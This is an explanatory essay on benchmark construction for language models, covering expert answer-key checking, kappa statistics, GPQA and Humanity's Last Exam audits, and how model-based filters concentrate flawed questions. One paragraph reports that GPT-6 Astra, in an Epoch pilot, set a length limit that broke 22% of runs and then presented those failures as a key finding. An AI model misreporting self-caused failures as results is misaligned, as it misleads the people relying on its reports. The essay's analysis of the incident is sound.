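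Arena-Hard became less useful over time because its opponent was fixed. Once every new model beats an old GPT-4 nearly every time, the wins carry little information. Many newer comparisons instead use ratings, which allow new opponents to be added. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes an Artificial Analysis benchmark with 55 tasks in building interactive 3D scenes. Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1,204. On the usual Elo scale, a 67-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons. These two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, but Claude Opus 5.5, at 1,202, is practically tied with Sonnet.

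A person can also replace the old opponent. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a freelance project with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which an agent did at least as well as the professional rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Unlike an Elo rating, this score can be interpreted without reference to other models. But a developer can't learn from either one what was wrong with the losing answers. Akyürek and colleagues criticize preference rankings in general for this, and it is a good reason to use a rubric where experts can write one.

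### The argument over strict and open tasks

Strict grading limits what a benchmark can include. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) suggest in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this limit is one reason AI's economic impact seems to grow more slowly than its benchmark scores. Even Arena-Hard, which is graded loosely, ended up with mostly technical problems because its selection process favoured prompts with specific requests.

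Hong and colleagues gave six models real work from Epoch AI, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The 11 tasks covered areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. The models got about as much context as a new employee would, one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to each other's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

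That is still a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the reply length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An expert reading the report can catch that mistake, but grading with an answer key would catch it only if the key's author had foreseen it.

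Epoch tested newer models in November, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The index seems to miss a difference that matters a lot to employers.

I would not put too much weight on one gap, however.

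Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. Over 11 tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points is larger than chance would usually produce, but not by much. The models' predecessors tied at 65% in October, when their index scores were also close, so the hand-graded results conflicted with the index in only one of the two rounds.

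The same two models rank in the opposite order on another set of work tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they consider it bad at software engineering. Both results could be right because the jobs are different, so open tasks won't give an employer a single answer about which model is better at "real work" either.

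Defenders of strict items reply that loose grading adds noise and bias. Bias is the bigger problem, because adding tasks and graders reduces noise, but a hundred judges who all prefer long answers can all pick the wrong winner. Li and colleagues had to correct for judge models that favoured longer answers and answers they had written themselves. Grading by human experts also takes a lot of work. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished mathematics, needed thirty referees for 39 proofs written in ordinary prose. The referees could give credit for a proof that needed only minor repairs, which the proof checker Lean can't do, but they would have to grade a new set of proofs for every new model.

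A strict grader can be consistently wrong, which weakens this reply. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro run without human judgment, yet about 30% of the tasks are broken. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't correct for this or cover abilities that the benchmark leaves out.

An author can often use different grading methods for different parts of a task. In the Lagos example, a program could check the two population figures, and only the explanation and the advice to the editor would need a judge. Reporting the two scores separately would also show whether a model lost marks on facts or on judgement.

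## Using expert agreement to check the answer

Non-experts can spot some flaws in a question, such as a missing date, but only a chemist can say whether the official answer to a graduate-level chemistry question is right, and chemists make mistakes too. Benchmark developers therefore ask several experts to work on the same question and treat their agreement as evidence that the official answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on whether the experts would make the same mistakes.

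### From two experts' answers to a decision

1. Choose at least two experts who work in the question's own field and had no part in writing it.
2. Have the author write out a full solution, and keep it and the key from the experts.
3. Have each expert answer alone, give reasons and note any problem with the wording.
4. Compare the answers with each other and with the key.
5. If any of them differ, show the author and the experts each other's reasoning and let the author reply.
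6. Keep the item, repair it or drop it, by a rule that was in place before anyone answered.

Step 1 needs experts in the question's specific subject, not just people with a general qualification. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist worked only on subjects in which they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. The researchers warn that checking can get much harder even slightly outside an expert's own area.

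Writing out the solution can expose errors in the answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a set of mathematics questions whose contributors had to submit a derivation with each answer. In several cases, writing the derivation revealed a mistake, and the contributor corrected the answer. More errors, some major, emerged after the collection closed and all the contributors could read one another's solutions.

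The experts shouldn't see the answer key before they answer, because someone who has seen a plausible answer tends to look for reasons to accept it. The question author's reply to a dissenting expert matters because the expert may be wrong, as SimpleQA's third trainer sometimes was.

A rule for step 6 could look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both experts match the key | Keep the item, after reading their comments |
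| One differs, then explains their own mistake | Keep the item |
| One differs, and the author can't answer the objection | Repair the item and find two new experts |
| Both give the same answer, and it isn't the key | Assume the key is wrong unless the author can show otherwise |
| Everyone has seen all the evidence and they still disagree | Treat the disagreement as reasonable |

A repaired item needs new experts because the old ones have now seen the solution.

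### Agreement beyond chance

Two experts who pick at random among four options will agree on about 25% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the experts reached:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two experts who agree on 80 of 100 four-option items have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.73. The calculation is the same as the correction for guessing on a multiple-choice test, except that one expert's answers replace the answer key.

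A hundred items give only a rough estimate of kappa. The standard error of the observed agreement is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 gives a standard error of about 0.05 for kappa, so the true value could be anywhere between 0.63 and 0.84.

Chance agreement is 25% only if the experts use all four options about equally often. If two graders mark essays as pass or fail and each passes 90% of them, they would agree by chance on 82% of the essays (0.9² + 0.1²), so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. If each grader passed half of the essays, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the answers deserved the same mark. For short answers without options, chance agreement is close to zero, so kappa is nearly the same as the plain percentage.

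Kappa describes a set of items and the people who judged them. It can't tell an author whether to keep any particular item.

### When agreement shows that an answer is right

Suppose two experts each choose the right option 80% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the items. Each expert chooses any given wrong option 0.2/3 of the time, so both choose the same wrong option on 3 × (0.2/3)², or 1.3%, of the items. When they agree, their answer is therefore right 64/65.3 of the time, or about 98%.

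Now suppose that 10% of the items lead both experts to the same wrong answer, and the other 90% behave as before. For example, both experts might answer "Venus" to "Which planet is nearest to Earth on average?" Venus comes closest to Earth, but it spends long periods on the far side of the Sun, and Mercury is nearer on average.

| | Independent errors | 10% of items mislead both |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.0% | 57.6% |
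| Both choose the same wrong option | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| They disagree | 34.7% | 31.2% |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98% | 84% |

In the second case the experts agree slightly more often, and kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.58, but their agreed answers are much less reliable. A developer who looked only at kappa would think the items had improved.

Adding a third expert doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. If errors are independent, an answer that all three agree on is right 99.8% of the time. With the misleading items included, the figure is 82%, slightly worse than with two experts, because the three always agree on the misleading items but agree less often than two would on the rest. Choosing experts who learned the subject in different places, or having them reach the answer by different methods, helps more because it makes them less likely to share a mistake.

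Developers can also measure how accurate their experts are by hiding items with known answers among the others. Huang and colleagues used hidden tests for a quarter of the claims their specialists checked. Most of these were real sentences into which the team had inserted an error. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they still judged only 60.8% of them correctly.

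The team then had an AI agent challenge the existing verdicts with evidence, and asked the specialists to decide which side had the better case. Over four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The new task doesn't explain all of that gain, because the agents also improved from round to round. Checking a claim in a long report is also different from answering an exam question. Still, the result suggests that experts are better at judging between two reasoned answers than at producing a verdict alone, which is a good reason not to skip step 5.

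### How GPQA checked its questions

GPQA, a 2023 set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, relied heavily on expert agreement to check its answers. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field answered it and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question before a third expert answered it. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried each question with free use of the web, to show that searching wasn't enough to answer it.

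Experts agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. Non-experts agreed 34% of the time, despite spending an average of more than half an hour on each question (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026). After correcting for guessing among four options, those figures become 53% and 12%.

The 65% agreement rate doesn't show whether the expert or the key was wrong when they differed. The rate would be the same if every key were correct and experts were right 65% of the time, or if experts were always right and 35% of the keys were wrong. It would also be about the same if writers and experts were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, since they would then agree on 65.3% of the questions.

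GPQA narrows this down using the experts' written comments. In a quarter of the cases where an expert disagreed with the answer key, the expert later described their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74% (65 + 35/4).

That figure covers all the questions the creators collected. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset on which most developers report scores, was stricter. It included a question only if both experts answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Most of the non-experts also had to get the question wrong.

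The allowance for an expert's mistake is important. If both experts had to be right, and each was right 80% of the time, the rule would throw out 36% of sound questions. It would probably discard the hardest ones first, since experts are more likely to make mistakes on those.

Diamond can still contain errors, because an expert may choose the answer marked correct for a bad reason. One of GPQA's creators put the share of objectively correct questions between 74% and 100%. He thought mistaken agreement was rare but had not measured it. The arithmetic above predicts about 4 bad questions among the 198 if errors were independent, and about 32 if a tenth of the original questions misled everyone. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) reports a re-check in which other experts marked seven questions as unreliable because they disagreed with the question writers. Seven is much closer to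 4 than to 32, although the new experts could share a misconception with the original ones.

Two experts can also agree on an answer to a badly written question. One physics question referred to the "Kraus operators" of a quantum state, but only operations on states have them. The first expert made a mistake, accepted the writer's answer and said they liked the question. The second expert pointed out the faulty wording and suggested a correction. But writers revised questions only after the first expert's review, so the error stayed in. A revision after the last review would have fixed it.

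### Can a test with mistakes still be useful?

The physics item drew public criticism, and one of GPQA's creators replied that some mistakes don't make a benchmark useless. He treats the rate of expert agreement as a ceiling. If up to 26% of the questions may be bad, scores below 74% still show which model knows more science. Above 74%, further gains partly reflect a model's skill at predicting question writers' mistakes, so the benchmark is worse at comparing models' knowledge in that range.

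Suppose 26% of the questions are bad, and every model matches the answer key on a quarter of them by luck. A model that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly scores 65.7% overall, and one that answers 60% correctly scores 50.9%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 15, but the stronger model still ranks first.

The argument assumes that models learn to answer sound questions before they learn to match the answer keys of bad ones. This assumption is safe enough when the gap between two models' scores is large, but risky when it is small. If the weaker model could answer 75% of the sound questions and matched the keys on 40% of the bad ones, it would score 65.9% and outscore the stronger model. Developers often advertise leads smaller than this, which the argument does not support.

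The 74% isn't a ceiling on accuracy for Diamond, because those questions went through further selection. It isn't a firm ceiling for the full set either, because some of the remaining disagreements must be experts' mistakes on good questions.

The second part of the defence is that developers can raise agreement in ways that make a test worse. If they collect questions from the web or have a model generate them, experts may agree on nearly every answer, but a high score may show little about ability in science. Questions written carefully by people are expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, with experts earning almost $100 an hour. By its creator's rough breakdown, each question takes two hours, with half an hour for writing, 15 minutes for each of the two experts and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts.

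### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) checked many more questions, but less thoroughly. After testing against current models, about 13,000 submissions went to reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields. One to three reviewers scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. Organisers and trained reviewers then approved the final questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* reports that reviewers had each question author's rationale but weren't expected to verify it if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions take a specialist far longer. So reviewers mainly checked whether a question was precise and followed the guidelines, and left much of the responsibility for the answer's correctness with its author.

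Cost was probably one reason for this. If two experts each spent half an hour on every question, checking 13,000 questions would take 13,000 hours and cost $1.3 million at GPQA's rate of pay. HLE's prize fund for question writers was $500,000. Checking only the final 2,500 questions this way would have cost about $250,000.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research conflicted with 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its check.

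HLE's organisers reported lower figures, with a final estimate of 15.4% expert disagreement for the whole public set. They recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of the questions. When a student found an apparent error, the organisers, the student and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. The first audit exposed common problems, such as answers that relied on rounded numbers, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions before the second audit.

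After FutureHouse's audit, the HLE team arranged a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18% of them. That share would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question. Both figures appear in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper published in *Nature*.

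| Figure | Questions | What counts against an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 29 ± 3.7% | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research conflicts with it |
| 25% | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees |
| About 18% | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection stands after several reviews and the author's reply |
| 15.4% | All subjects | An auditor's objection stands after discussion with the author |

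The 29% and 15.4% figures differ mostly because they cover different questions and follow different rules. In similar subjects, if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the organisers' figure is close to FutureHouse's.

Counting a question as flawed whenever one reviewer objects overstates how many questions are flawed, and the overstatement grows with the number of reviewers. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of sound questions, three reviewers will together flag about 14% of them. The organisers give a better reason for using several reviewers. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted.

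The consensus figures have the opposite weakness, because an author has usually spent more time on the question than anyone else and may win an argument despite being wrong. The estimate for the whole set is also uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way if each audit covered 200 questions, as the *Nature* version says (the preprint says 300).

The organisers also defend some of the disputed answers. They say outside reviewers treated some multiple-choice questions as open-ended and looked for sources to support the answer, when the questions asked only for the most plausible option. That's a fair objection, but only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, so it may not explain many of the disputes.

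Another of their explanations is that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily check in published work. A conflict with the literature therefore doesn't prove an answer wrong, but other experts may have no way to confirm the answer either. Such a question might be an excellent test for the few people who have done the experiment, but it lacks the objectivity that a benchmark item needs.

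These figures don't measure the share of wrong keys, because experts may dispute a correct key or agree on a wrong one. But even by the lower estimate, the experts who checked the chemistry and biology questions were not convinced by about one key in six, so small differences between models' scores on those questions mean very little.

### When experts have good reasons to disagree

Experts sometimes still disagree after seeing the same evidence. For example, "At what age should a woman at average risk of breast cancer start regular screening?" has several defensible answers. In 2024, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended starting at 40. The American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening from 45 but gives women the option to start at 40, and Britain's National Health Service starts inviting women at about 50. The organisations differ in how they weigh early detection against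 false alarms and unnecessary treatment, so asking more doctors wouldn't produce a single right answer.

The author could accept 40, 45 and 50, but almost anyone who has heard of breast screening would guess one of those numbers, so the question would test very little. Accepting several answers works better when the key still excludes most wrong answers. For example, chemists disagree about whether lanthanum or lutetium belongs directly below yttrium in the periodic table, but a key that accepts both still excludes every other element.

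The author could instead ask what a named guideline says: "At what age did the US Preventive Services Task Force recommend in 2024 that women at average risk start breast screening?" The correct answer is now 40, and two experts can confirm it in a minute. Like the census question about Lagos, the question now tests recall. That suits a benchmark for an assistant that has to follow American guidelines, but not one meant to test medical judgement. Questions about law need a similar change, and HLE's instructions to reviewers include adding "as of 2024" to them. They usually also need a named country or state.

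If the benchmark is meant to test the judgement itself, the author should drop the short-answer item. The author could instead set a longer task in which the model makes the case for starting at 40 and the case for starting at 50, and grade the arguments with a rubric.

Dropping every contested question makes a benchmark easier to defend but less representative. Medicine would lose more questions than arithmetic, and the remaining medical questions would test more settled facts and fewer of the decisions on which doctors disagree. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the contested questions separately and leaving them out of the score. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with 689 uncertain HLE questions, and labels each with the kind of expert who might be able to settle it.

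## Making a question hard for the right reason

A question with one settled answer still has to be hard enough to tell current models apart. Most ways of lowering models' scores on a question make it a worse test. Suppose an author wants to test planning with times and asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 09:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes. The correct answer is 12:15. The table shows five changes that would make models fail more often.

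| Change | New version | What the extra difficulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | You then need 20 minutes to change trains. The second line runs every 45 minutes from 08:00 and takes 1 hour 10 minutes. When do you arrive? (14:25) | Planning with times |
| Obscure fact | When did the first morning express from Leeds reach London in the summer of 1937? | Memory for old timetables |
| Trick | An electric train leaves at 09:40, heading north into the wind. Which way does its smoke blow? | Spotting a false assumption |
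| Confusing wording | A train leaves neither before nor after 09:40 and fails to arrive any sooner or later than 2 hours 35 minutes from then. When is it no longer travelling? | Untangling a sentence |
| Wrong key | The original question, with the key 11:15 | Nothing |

Requiring a model to make a connection can make a question harder by demanding more of the ability under test. Other changes can also lower the score from 95% to 60% without demanding more of that ability, so someone has to read the questions to find out what caused the drop.

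Whether a difficulty is relevant depends on the ability being tested. The 1937 question would be fair in a test of railway history, just as SimpleQA's obscure questions are fair in a test of recall. In other tests, questions can end up obscure by accident. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted questions about everyday life in Taiwan, and at first kept only those that models couldn't answer without the source article. That left them with questions about details like registration fees and edition numbers, so they abandoned the method.

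### How often benchmarks justify what they measure

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading AI conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. They examined construct validity, which is how well a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. They recommend, among other things, that a benchmark measure only that ability.

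It is difficult to make a question hard for the right reason because every question also requires skills it isn't meant to test. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 21.1% required a particular output format, which can cause a model to fail. A question about commonsense reasoning also requires knowledge. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, uses arithmetic to test reasoning, but it also requires reading comprehension. Bean and colleagues suggest testing these other skills separately and letting models retry when the format might be the problem. For GSM8K, they suggest letting a model give its answer as an expression for the grader to evaluate, so that a multiplication mistake wouldn't count as a failure to reason.

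Only 53.4% of the papers in the review gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. If anything, that figure is too high, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". These figures are rough, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.524). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

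### How HLE filtered its questions

Benchmark developers can test draft questions on current models and keep only the ones the models fail, so they don't have to judge difficulty in advance. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used this kind of filter before any human reviewer saw a question.

1. The author entered a question, its key and a full solution.
2. Several leading models tried to answer it. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image.
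3. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compared each answer with the key.
4. An exact-answer question passed if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if no more than one model got it right.
5. The questions that passed went on to the two rounds of human review.

The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 questions, and 2,500 are in the final public set. The prize was $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

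The multiple-choice rule allows for lucky guesses. Suppose four models know nothing about a five-option question and guess. The chance that all four are wrong is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so a rule that required every model to fail would reject this very hard question 59% of the time. Allowing one right answer reduces that to 18%. (The paper's main text words the rule differently, saying that the models must do worse on average than random guessing. With four models and five options, a single right answer would break that rule.)

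*Humanity's Last Exam* acknowledges that a question can stump models without testing advanced knowledge. Its second-round reviewers had to give low scores to "artificially difficult" questions, such as those requiring a calculator, which the models didn't have. First-round reviewers had to check that the models' answers were actually wrong, because the automatic comparison sometimes rejected correct ones. If a reviewer missed such an error, a question that a model had answered correctly could enter the benchmark as a hard one.

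### Why a model filter concentrates errors

When a question has a wrong answer key, a model that answers correctly gets no credit, so a filter that keeps only the questions models fail will treat this as a sign of difficulty. Suppose writers submit 1,000 drafts, 5% of which are flawed, and the models fail every flawed draft and 10% of the sound ones. Then 50 flawed drafts and 95 sound ones pass the filter, so about 34% of the questions that remain (50/145) are flawed.

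If f is the share of drafts that are flawed and h is the share of sound drafts that defeat the models, the general formula is:

flawed share of survivors = f / (f + (1 − f)h)

| Sound drafts that defeat the models | Sound survivors | Flawed survivors | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The question writers are equally careful in every row, but the models get better from top to bottom. A team that repeats last year's filter with this year's models should therefore expect a larger share of bad questions, unless its writers make their questions much harder.

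If 5% of HLE's 70,000 attempts had been flawed and all of those had passed, they would have made up 3,500 of the 13,000 that passed, or 27%. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows the original flaw rate and some attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones. The organisers later estimated expert disagreement at 15.4%, but that was for the set after several rounds of review.

The assumption that models fail every flawed draft is too strong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* found that the share of flawed questions in GSM8K was higher than the error rate reported for leading models, so the models must have matched the answer key on some of the flawed ones. A model may read an ambiguous question the same way as its author, or it may have memorised the key. But if models failed only 80% of the flawed drafts, the 34% figure would fall only to 30%.

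Other simplifications probably make the calculation too optimistic. It assumes that hard and easy drafts are equally likely to be flawed, although authors presumably make more mistakes on hard ones. It also ignores revision. An author competing for a prize can keep changing a question until the models fail, and the question will then pass the filter whether the changes made it harder or less clear.

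Audits of questions that every tested model failed have found many flawed ones. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions about images from 18 existing benchmarks. They manually checked the 695 questions that all 12 models failed and found that 27.8% were flawed. *DatBench* (2026) used a judge model to review questions that every model had failed. The judge removed 335 of 693 such questions from ChartQAPro, a set about charts, and 131 of 342 from AI2D, a set about diagrams. These figures are less certain because a model made the decisions, and they include some questions whose images were too blurry to read.

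### What checking after the filter can do

Suppose expert reviewers catch 80% of flawed questions and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. If 50 flawed and 95 sound questions have passed the filter, 10 flawed and about 86 sound ones remain after review, so about 10% of the set is flawed. If the same 50 flawed questions passed with only 19 sound ones, 37% of the set is flawed after review. To reduce the flawed share to 5%, the reviewers would have to catch 91% of the flawed questions in the first example and 98% in the second.

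Doing the same check before the filter would leave the same questions, provided that flaws are as easy to find in hard drafts as in easy ones, but reviewers would have to read 1,000 drafts instead of 145. An error rate measured right after the check would also be misleading, because the filter would then raise it from about 1% to 10%. Developers should therefore measure the error rate on the final set.

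In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of accounting work by starting with 599 tasks and keeping the groups on which three models scored lowest. They then gave 20 of the tasks they kept to experts who hadn't seen them, and only one expert's answer differed from the reference answer. That is encouraging, but 20 is a small sample. Even if 20% of the tasks were flawed, a sample that size would include no more than one flawed task about 7% of the time.

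A less strict initial filter keeps more of the sound questions. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested 2,200 drafts on four models and kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. People then reviewed all 1,013, including the 147 that every model had missed.

Another option is to look for a gap between a strong model and a weak one. The filter in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) keeps a task if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's. This helps to exclude questions with wrong answer keys, because both models usually fail them. But the filter also keeps any task that the weak model never solves, so an unsolvable question can still get through. The developers therefore also had a model check the keys and compare them with other answers that came up repeatedly.

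### Why the models in the filter score lower

Suppose two equally good models, A and B, can each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions, including 500 that both can answer. If the author removes every question A can answer, 400 remain. A scores 0% on these, and B scores 25% because it can answer 100 of them. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores. If B came out a year after A, a chart of the scores from the first filter would seem to show rapid progress, even though B is no better than A.

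In practice, a model used to filter out questions it can answer still scores a little above zero on the rest, because its answers vary from run to run. On the finished HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. On the text-only questions, o3-mini, which wasn't used in the filter, scored 13.4%, while o1 scored 7.8%. The filter may explain some of that gap, but Grok 2 wasn't used in the filter either and scored only 3.2%.

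Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect more directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, by filtering four language benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score, but models built on the same base as the filter lost disproportionately more. The rankings also changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering. None scored above 45% after the strongest filter, and the scores were so close together that a few answers could change the order. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed.

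Those models are tiny by today's standards, but Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found a similar bias with recent ones. Ovcharov took 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and tried to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped the questions it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because the filter had selected questions on which Haiku's preferred option was wrong.

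GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filter, scored 51.5% on the same questions, also from the options alone. So the filter made the benchmark look free of this problem when tested with Haiku, but the problem remained for a stronger model. Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also generally lost more, although the correlation is only moderate (0.58) without one outlier.

A similar bias could affect the accounting benchmark, because Claude Opus 4.8 was in the filter and is also on the leaderboard. It scored 48.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't in the filter, scored 51.5%. The selection could explain part of this small gap. But GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was also in the filter, and if the two models fail on the same tasks, the selection lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score too.

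A mild filter does less damage. For their Taiwan benchmark, Huang and colleagues removed only the questions that all seven of their test models got right, which left 1,696 of 2,665. They then repeated the selection with six of the models and tested the seventh. Models of middling ability scored within 3 points of the average for the six, and the only change in the ranking was that two models less than a point apart on the full set swapped places. The benchmark still became outdated quickly. The seven models had scored between 46.9% and 74.6%, but within six weeks 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard were above that range, and the best scored 91.6%.

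If a developer uses a strict filter, it helps to filter with models from several companies. The developer should also mark those models on the leaderboard or leave them out of comparisons with later models.

### Other ways to make a question hard

An author can add reasoning steps, as in the train question with a connection. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) revised each task to demand more of the intended skills until two reference models both scored below 70%. This method still uses models to judge difficulty, but it doesn't require them to fail every question. Adding length wasn't enough in one task, where the developers kept adding clauses to an expression and a model kept getting it right by using Python to evaluate the whole thing.

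Another method is to write a family of questions that differ only in the number of steps, such as train journeys with one, two and three connections. If scores fall steadily as connections are added, the extra steps are probably the cause. If models solve the three-connection questions but fail a one-connection question, the author should check the answer key for the one they failed. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes a program that generates questions this way, by combining clues to an entity, facts about it and a calculation. Scores fell as the questions became more complex. But people judged only 76% of the questions valid, so a generated family needs checking as well.

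An author can also set a target for how long an expert should need, such as two hours. That target doesn't depend on any model, so it doesn't favour one over another, and timing an expert also provides an independent check of the answer key. Timing experts is expensive, though. Three experts working for two hours each at GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour would cost $600 per question, or $1.5 million for a benchmark the size of HLE. A question can also take a long time because it is tedious. Adding 200 six-digit numbers by hand is slow, but it would be easy for a model with a calculator. The experts should therefore note what took them so long.

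If a question is meant to test reasoning, its writer should check whether a web search turns up the answer. HLE's organisers compared models with and without web search. When a model got a question right only with search, a person examined the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Models' scores hardly changed afterwards, but this is weak evidence of how well the check worked, because the models took the test without search and had mostly been failing the removed questions anyway.

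A question can pass a search check without testing reasoning. A question about an unpublished laboratory result would pass because the answer isn't online, but a model might have no way to work it out either.

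## Measuring how well a question separates models

A model filter finds questions that certain models fail, but it doesn't show whether stronger models do better on those questions than weaker ones. To find out, a developer needs a response matrix, a table of which questions each model got right, for models that differ clearly in ability.

### Five items and nine models

Suppose nine models take a long test, and its developer wants to judge five of the items. On the rest of the test, three strong models score 90, 85 and 80%, three middling models score 60, 55 and 50%, and three weak models score 30, 25 and 20%. The table shows their results on the five items, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

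| Score on the rest of the test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 55 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The share correct is the simplest measure of difficulty. Three of the nine models get item A right, so its share correct is 33%. Items D and E have the same share, although they are much worse questions.

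The discrimination index is the share of strong models that get the item right minus the share of weak models that do. For item A, it is 100% − 0%, or 1. Models in the middle don't count toward the index.

The point-biserial correlation uses every model's score. It is the ordinary correlation between the results on one item, as ones and zeros, and the scores on the rest of the test:

r = (M₁ − M₀)/s × √(p(1 − p))

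Here M₁ is the average score of the models that got the item right, M₀ is the average of those that got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of models that got the item right. The models that got item A right average 85 and the others average 40, a difference of 45. The standard deviation is 24.83, so r is 45/24.83 × √(⅓ × ⅔), or 0.85.

| Item | Who gets it right | Share correct | Strong minus weak | Point-biserial correlation |
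|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The strong models | 33% | 1 | 0.85 |
| B | The strong and middling models | 67% | 1 | 0.85 |
| C | Every model | 100% | 0 | Undefined |
| D | The weak models | 33% | −1 | −0.85 |
| E | One model from each group | 33% | 0 | 0 |

Item C's correlation can't be calculated because every model got it right. Item E may be ambiguous, or the three models may have guessed. The developer should look at item D first, starting with its answer key, because the strong models may be giving the correct answer while the weak ones share the author's mistake.

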